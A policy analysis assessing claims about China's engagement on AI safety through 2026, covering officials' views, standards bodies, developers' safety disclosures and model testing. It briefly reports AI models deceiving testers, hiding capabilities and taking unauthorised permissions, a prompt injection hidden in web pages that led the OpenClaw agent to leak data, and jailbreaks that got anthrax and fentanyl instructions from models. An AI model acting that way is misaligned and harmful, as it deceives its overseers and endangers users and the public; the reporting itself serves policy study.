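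Triolo and McGuire could both be right, because none of these steps requires the two countries to trust each other much or to stop competing. The domestic rules are probably the hardest part, at least in Washington, where the president had just promised not to stifle the industry. Melanie Sisson of Brookings added that the channel would have to handle both accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, and that a government receiving a warning may not be able to tell which it is dealing with. If nuclear command systems were involved, she said, the message should go to the two leaders quickly.

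## Which of the analysts' claims have held up?

Evidence from inside China is a better test of the engagement camp's five claims than whether talks continue. Governments can stop or restart talks for reasons unrelated to what Chinese scientists fear or what Chinese regulators do. By the end of 2026, Xi had spoken publicly about losing control of AI, and outsiders had examined hundreds of Chinese model releases. The table gives a verdict on each claim and a result that would have counted against it.

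| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some Chinese scientists and officials fear an AI catastrophe | Right about scientists; partly right about officials, who know of the danger but rank it low | Advisers dropping the subject, or official guidelines dismissing loss of control as a Western scare |
| Beijing will attend meetings and sign what they produce | Mostly right, for texts that ask for little | Refused invitations, or refusal to sign even general statements |
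| Taking part will strengthen safety policy in China | Guidelines changed, binding duties hardly did, and the effect of foreign meetings is unproven | Guidelines that still covered only content and data after three years of contact |
| Official contact, once begun, will continue | Wrong from 2024 to 2026; too early to judge since | A lapse like the one after Geneva |
| Governments can keep safety apart from rivalry | Half right: they talk while competing, but bring the rivalry with them | Either side ending safety talks over chips, or trading one for the other |

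### How worried are Chinese officials?

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency plans should "ensure AI is always under human control", in DW's translation. The phrase alone is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI, because Chinese officials have long called for "controllable" AI, by which they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, pointed instead to the speech's use of *shikong*, "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the conference, she called it Xi's first known mention of that risk in AI. He had raised the risk at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

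In 2023 Garfinkel and Heim could say only that "Chinese actors" were interested in global governance, so the evidence about officials has improved. But Arcesati doubted that Xi meant quite what Western safety researchers mean. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, took human control to include preserving people's judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought that Chinese leaders had treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while their own models lagged. Now that those models are near the frontier, she argued, leaders who want influence abroad have to show that they share foreign concerns. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic".

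The speech supports either reading. According to Renmin University of China (2026), Xi followed his call for human control by urging countries to oppose "overstretching" national security, which is how Beijing usually describes American technology restrictions. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) treated the speech mainly as a challenge to American dominance.

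How officials rank loss of control against other dangers is more informative than whether they mention it. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report that ranked AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT's researchers gave loss of control over human-level AI very high severity but low likelihood in the near term, and so placed it at "medium-low priority". They ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium. For loss of control, CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Plenty of Western researchers would also call it unlikely in the near term, so the ranking is not a sign of bad faith. But it falls well short of the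 joint statement Garfinkel and Heim had hoped for, which would have called extreme risks a global priority. CAICT wrote the report before the agent break-ins of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

The security services have emphasized other risks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in a cybersecurity magazine and put threats to the regime's "political security" first, according to a Newsweek report relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti. The others included attacks on infrastructure, foreign espionage and limits on technology exports. Loss of control over AI systems was not on the list.

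The engagement camp was therefore right that the fear existed in China and could reach the top of the state. But Beijing did not rank the danger as Western safety groups do, and the evidence from 2023 did not suggest that it did.

### Guidelines without duties

In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI forecast how Chinese rules might come to cover frontier risks. Chinese developers already had to register their services and assess their own safety. Ng said that if regulators became concerned, they "could plausibly" expand those assessments to test whether a model would help with biological weapons.

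She also described how the drafts so far had treated frontier risks. In February 2024 TC260, the standards committee that does much of this work, advised companies to watch for deception, self-replication and weapons misuse. In May it left these out of the first draft of the more authoritative national standard. In September it discussed frontier risks at length in a new AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance. The committee has revised the framework twice. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the second version about abuse of open models and loss of control. The third version came out on 14 September 2026, nine days before Xi began his visit to Washington, so Beijing may have timed the release partly for American readers. According to Arab48, it covers models that take permissions or outside resources without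 authorisation, deceive their testers or hide what they can do.

The committee's guidance has thus moved steadily from content and data towards the risks that worried the delegates at Bletchley, as the third claim required. Binding rules have moved much less. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported a finding by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do, and that Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. On that reading, regulators have not taken the step that Ng thought possible.

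Chinese authorities have moved fastest on harms they can already see. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and trick OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says drew more than a million views on one social network. A later TC260 report on agents dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures. It also proposed limits on agents' autonomy, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* read as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

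It is harder to show that foreign meetings caused any of this. The best evidence is in the official study materials for the Third Plenum of July 2024, which Xi co-edited. Ng noted that they referred favourably to the AI safety summits and classed AI safety with biological security and natural disasters, so somebody close to the leadership approved of the summits. But the same passage praised the European Union's AI legislation and some American standards, which Chinese officials could have read without attending the Bletchley summit. TC260 would probably have moved in the same direction anyway as models became more capable.

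China may tighten its AI rules further. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival, though he concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law now. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's July speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. In October Beijing introduced export controls on AI. Concordia AI judged that they would not end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Arcesati had warned in July that such controls might come from fear of leaking know-how rather than fear of the models.

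### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Its researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical papers for a specific safety result tied to a named model, such as how often it refused harmful requests. They found such a result for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those had a result available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

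The percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers counted each size and version separately and did not extend a flagship model's results to its smaller relatives, so a company that tested one flagship and released nine variants would score 10 per cent. They also counted 116 research models alongside 741 products. SemiAnalysis warned that a missing result doesn't prove that no test was done, and that naming habits differ too much to rank the companies by percentage. It gave no equivalent figure for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches.

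The best available comparison with Western companies is an index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk. In the December 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) all scored in the D range, and none had a public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Zhipu had promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments. But the institute credited the Chinese companies with stronger accountability in some respects, because Chinese law requires them to label AI content and report incidents.

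Western companies scored poorly on the largest dangers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, gave no company more than a C- for existential safety. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. The reviewers worked largely from public documents, so a company that tests privately and publishes little will score badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or the French developer Mistral.

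### What tests of the models show

Concordia AI has begun to test models itself. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers worldwide. Concordia scored each model's capability and safety and tracked a combined risk index for each of four dangers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index reached by any model rose over the year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological weapons, 17 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for loss of control.

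Risk scores varied among Chinese models. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude kept consistently low risk scores. Scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax on cyber, biological and chemical risk rose early and then fell, while the score for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biology. The model whose score rose sharply on loss of control was American, xAI's Grok. Only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80 against 31 jailbreaks, which are methods of tricking a model into breaking its rules. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, which Concordia treats as an early warning for loss of control.

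In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That finding concerns developers in general and is not evidence that China has failed. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the rise.

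CAICT's own tests are a reason to doubt the safeguards on Chinese models. It rated nine of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a user could get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. CAICT deserves some credit for publishing poor results about Chinese companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT invites companies to register for its 2026 assessments, which is much weaker than requiring a test before release.

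The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does more. In 2025 it and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks along with test results, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added ways of reducing the dangers the tests had found. But the laboratory also builds its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to other developers' models before release. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, by a former Beijing resident, argues that money is a bigger obstacle than ideology for independent researchers. Western donors give an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent work in China gets almost no funding, partly because the law makes foreign funding difficult.

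Chinese AI companies showed signs of movement on safety in the autumn of 2026. Concordia reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi model in cyberattacks and that ByteDance had a new safety department. All three measures concern misuse or organisation more than loss of control, and the first two followed months of public alarm about AI agents breaking into other people's systems.

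### Attendance, continuity and rivalry

The evidence on the second claim is the most straightforward. Chinese officials attended every summit and endorsed three of the four final texts. The one they did not endorse, from Seoul, was the most specific on dangerous capabilities. The engagement camp can count this record as a success, though it had hoped for more demanding texts.

The fourth claim, that contact would persist, failed when the Geneva talks lapsed. The analysts had not explained what would sustain contact. Talks resumed under Trump, but this does not support the claim, because a different administration started them through a different channel. Xi did try to keep AI under discussion. When he met Trump in the autumn of 2025, he said the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI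 Safety in China #23*.

On the fifth claim, the two governments met about AI risk in September 2026, and neither ended the dialogue when they tightened or contested chip controls in November. That is more separation between the two issues than Beijing had accepted in Geneva. But in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found little sign that Chinese specialists see AI safety and chip controls as separate. In his conversations at the Shanghai conference, the most common request to Washington was to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists. Several people told him that chip controls made AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. This argument suits Beijing's interests, but it could also be true.

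The reaction to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shows the same difficulty. When he called in September for developers to slow the pace of frontier AI, Global Times alleged a "hidden agenda" against Chinese companies and China Daily called the idea a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer argued in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the danger. If she is right, the two countries can agree more easily on controls against hackers and terrorists than on anything that would slow China's AI progress.

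### The same few scientists

The engagement camp's evidence for shared concern came disproportionately from a few people who travel, speak English and sign international statements. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the CAIS statement in 2023, presented a plan for a Chinese safety network at the United Nations in 2024 and advised Bengio's scientific report. In November 2025 he led a study of catastrophic risk for China's World Internet Conference with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. These four activities are mostly evidence of Zeng's own concern rather than of wider concern in China. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan also appear often, and Singer and colleagues describe them, with Fu Ying, as the "policy entrepreneurs" behind CnAISDA.

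Some of the Chinese experts who warn about AI risks have access to the leadership, and a few people can matter a great deal if it listens to them. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 Shanghai conference about loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But an expert's warning may not change what an institution does. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, had spoken publicly about the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, yet his institute's 2025 report left them out, which Concordia called surprising. If an institute's report can omit risks that its own president has called important, analysts should be cautious about predicting state policy from professors' warnings.

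Some of the evidence was also circular. Concordia's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, listed Beijing's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration and its agreement to talk to Washington among its main findings. The engagement camp had argued that concern in China justified inviting Beijing. Once Beijing accepted, its acceptance became part of the evidence that the concern was real, although a government might accept for prestige. The report's count of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety is better evidence, since researchers gain little diplomatically by writing them.

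The most direct published criticism of a named analyst came from the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. Scott Singer had described the safeguards of leading developers in both countries as "a surprising consensus". The project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replied that the search for common ground must not hide the fact that the Party's goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, or that parts of what the state calls AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. For *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the project used a simple jailbreak to get instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl from DeepSeek and Qwen models in about five minutes. It did not report how many attempts failed, so the test does not show how often the jailbreak works, but CAICT's figures are consistent with the result.

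The critics are also a small group. Alex Colville covered Chinese AI for the China Media Project for two years before joining ASPI, where he has continued the argument. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (October 2026), he pointed out that Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that Z.ai had removed a list of software flaws its model had found and now sends such findings to state databases. He acknowledged that American law does not guarantee public disclosure either, and that he had found no Chinese paper admitting that an agent had broken out of a properly secured test environment.

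Later in 2025, Singer and his co-authors answered part of the criticism by reporting in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek had stayed out of the second round of domestic commitments. They added that compliance was uneven worldwide. Sheehan revised his view as the documents changed. In 2023 he named information control as a central goal of Chinese rules, and by 2025 he and Singer were describing growing concern about losing control of AI.

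Paul Triolo went furthest in criticising the field's habits. After the 2026 conference he wrote that foreign observers had spent two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, and that this may have been the wrong question. He thought China was building a network of laboratories, standards bodies and governance institutes, and that its thinking on safety had gone through a "major evolution" in a year. Graylin, who attended the same conference, reported in the same publication that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities" and that regulators still cared mainly about information. Both favour more contact with Beijing, so their politics can't explain the difference. Triolo spent much of his account on evaluators and institutes, and Graylin on companies and people close to regulators, which suggests that an analyst's conclusion depends heavily on which Chinese people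 he meets.

The defenders' best reply is that the reports were mostly descriptions, not predictions. For Concordia this is largely fair. Ng said what regulators could do if they became worried. When the World Internet Conference published Zeng's study, Concordia observed that discussion of frontier risk there came from experts and "not yet" from top political leaders, which is the distinction the critics wanted. The defence is weaker for the advice based on these descriptions. Heide's argument that a summit could influence Chinese policy while it was still forming was a prediction, as was the hope that contact would continue. A survey that covers only Chinese AI safety work can also leave a busy official with the impression that such work is typical of Chinese AI, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

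### What a diplomatic result can prove

The lapse in talks after Geneva is only weak evidence against the idea that Chinese officials feared AI, because officials who did fear it might well have stopped talking too. Even a Chinese delegation full of scientists who feared AI would have faced the same American election and the same dispute over chips. The lapse does count against the separate claim that official contact would last.

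Diplomatic successes are just as ambiguous, because a Chinese leader who didn't share the fear of catastrophic AI could have acted the same way. Beijing had reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not anyone in the leadership believed its sentence about catastrophic harm, since signing brought recognition and had no downside. In Shenzhen, as with the nuclear promise of 2024, Xi had good reason to support human control of military decisions whether or not he worried about AI alignment. The 2026 dialogue suited two presidents who needed trade talks to go well.

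Domestic rules are more revealing because they restrict China's own companies. If Beijing made Alibaba or DeepSeek hold back a model until it had passed a test for loss of control, the wish to look responsible abroad would be a poor explanation, especially during a race with American companies. Three years of guidelines have not produced such a rule. The incident channel offers another test, because reporting an accident in one of its own laboratories would embarrass the government. Schaefer thinks Beijing is serious about AI risk, but she expects that after a major incident China would close itself off rather than share what happened, as it did with COVID-19. Drexel and Kelley, who argue the other side, made much the same prediction in 2023.
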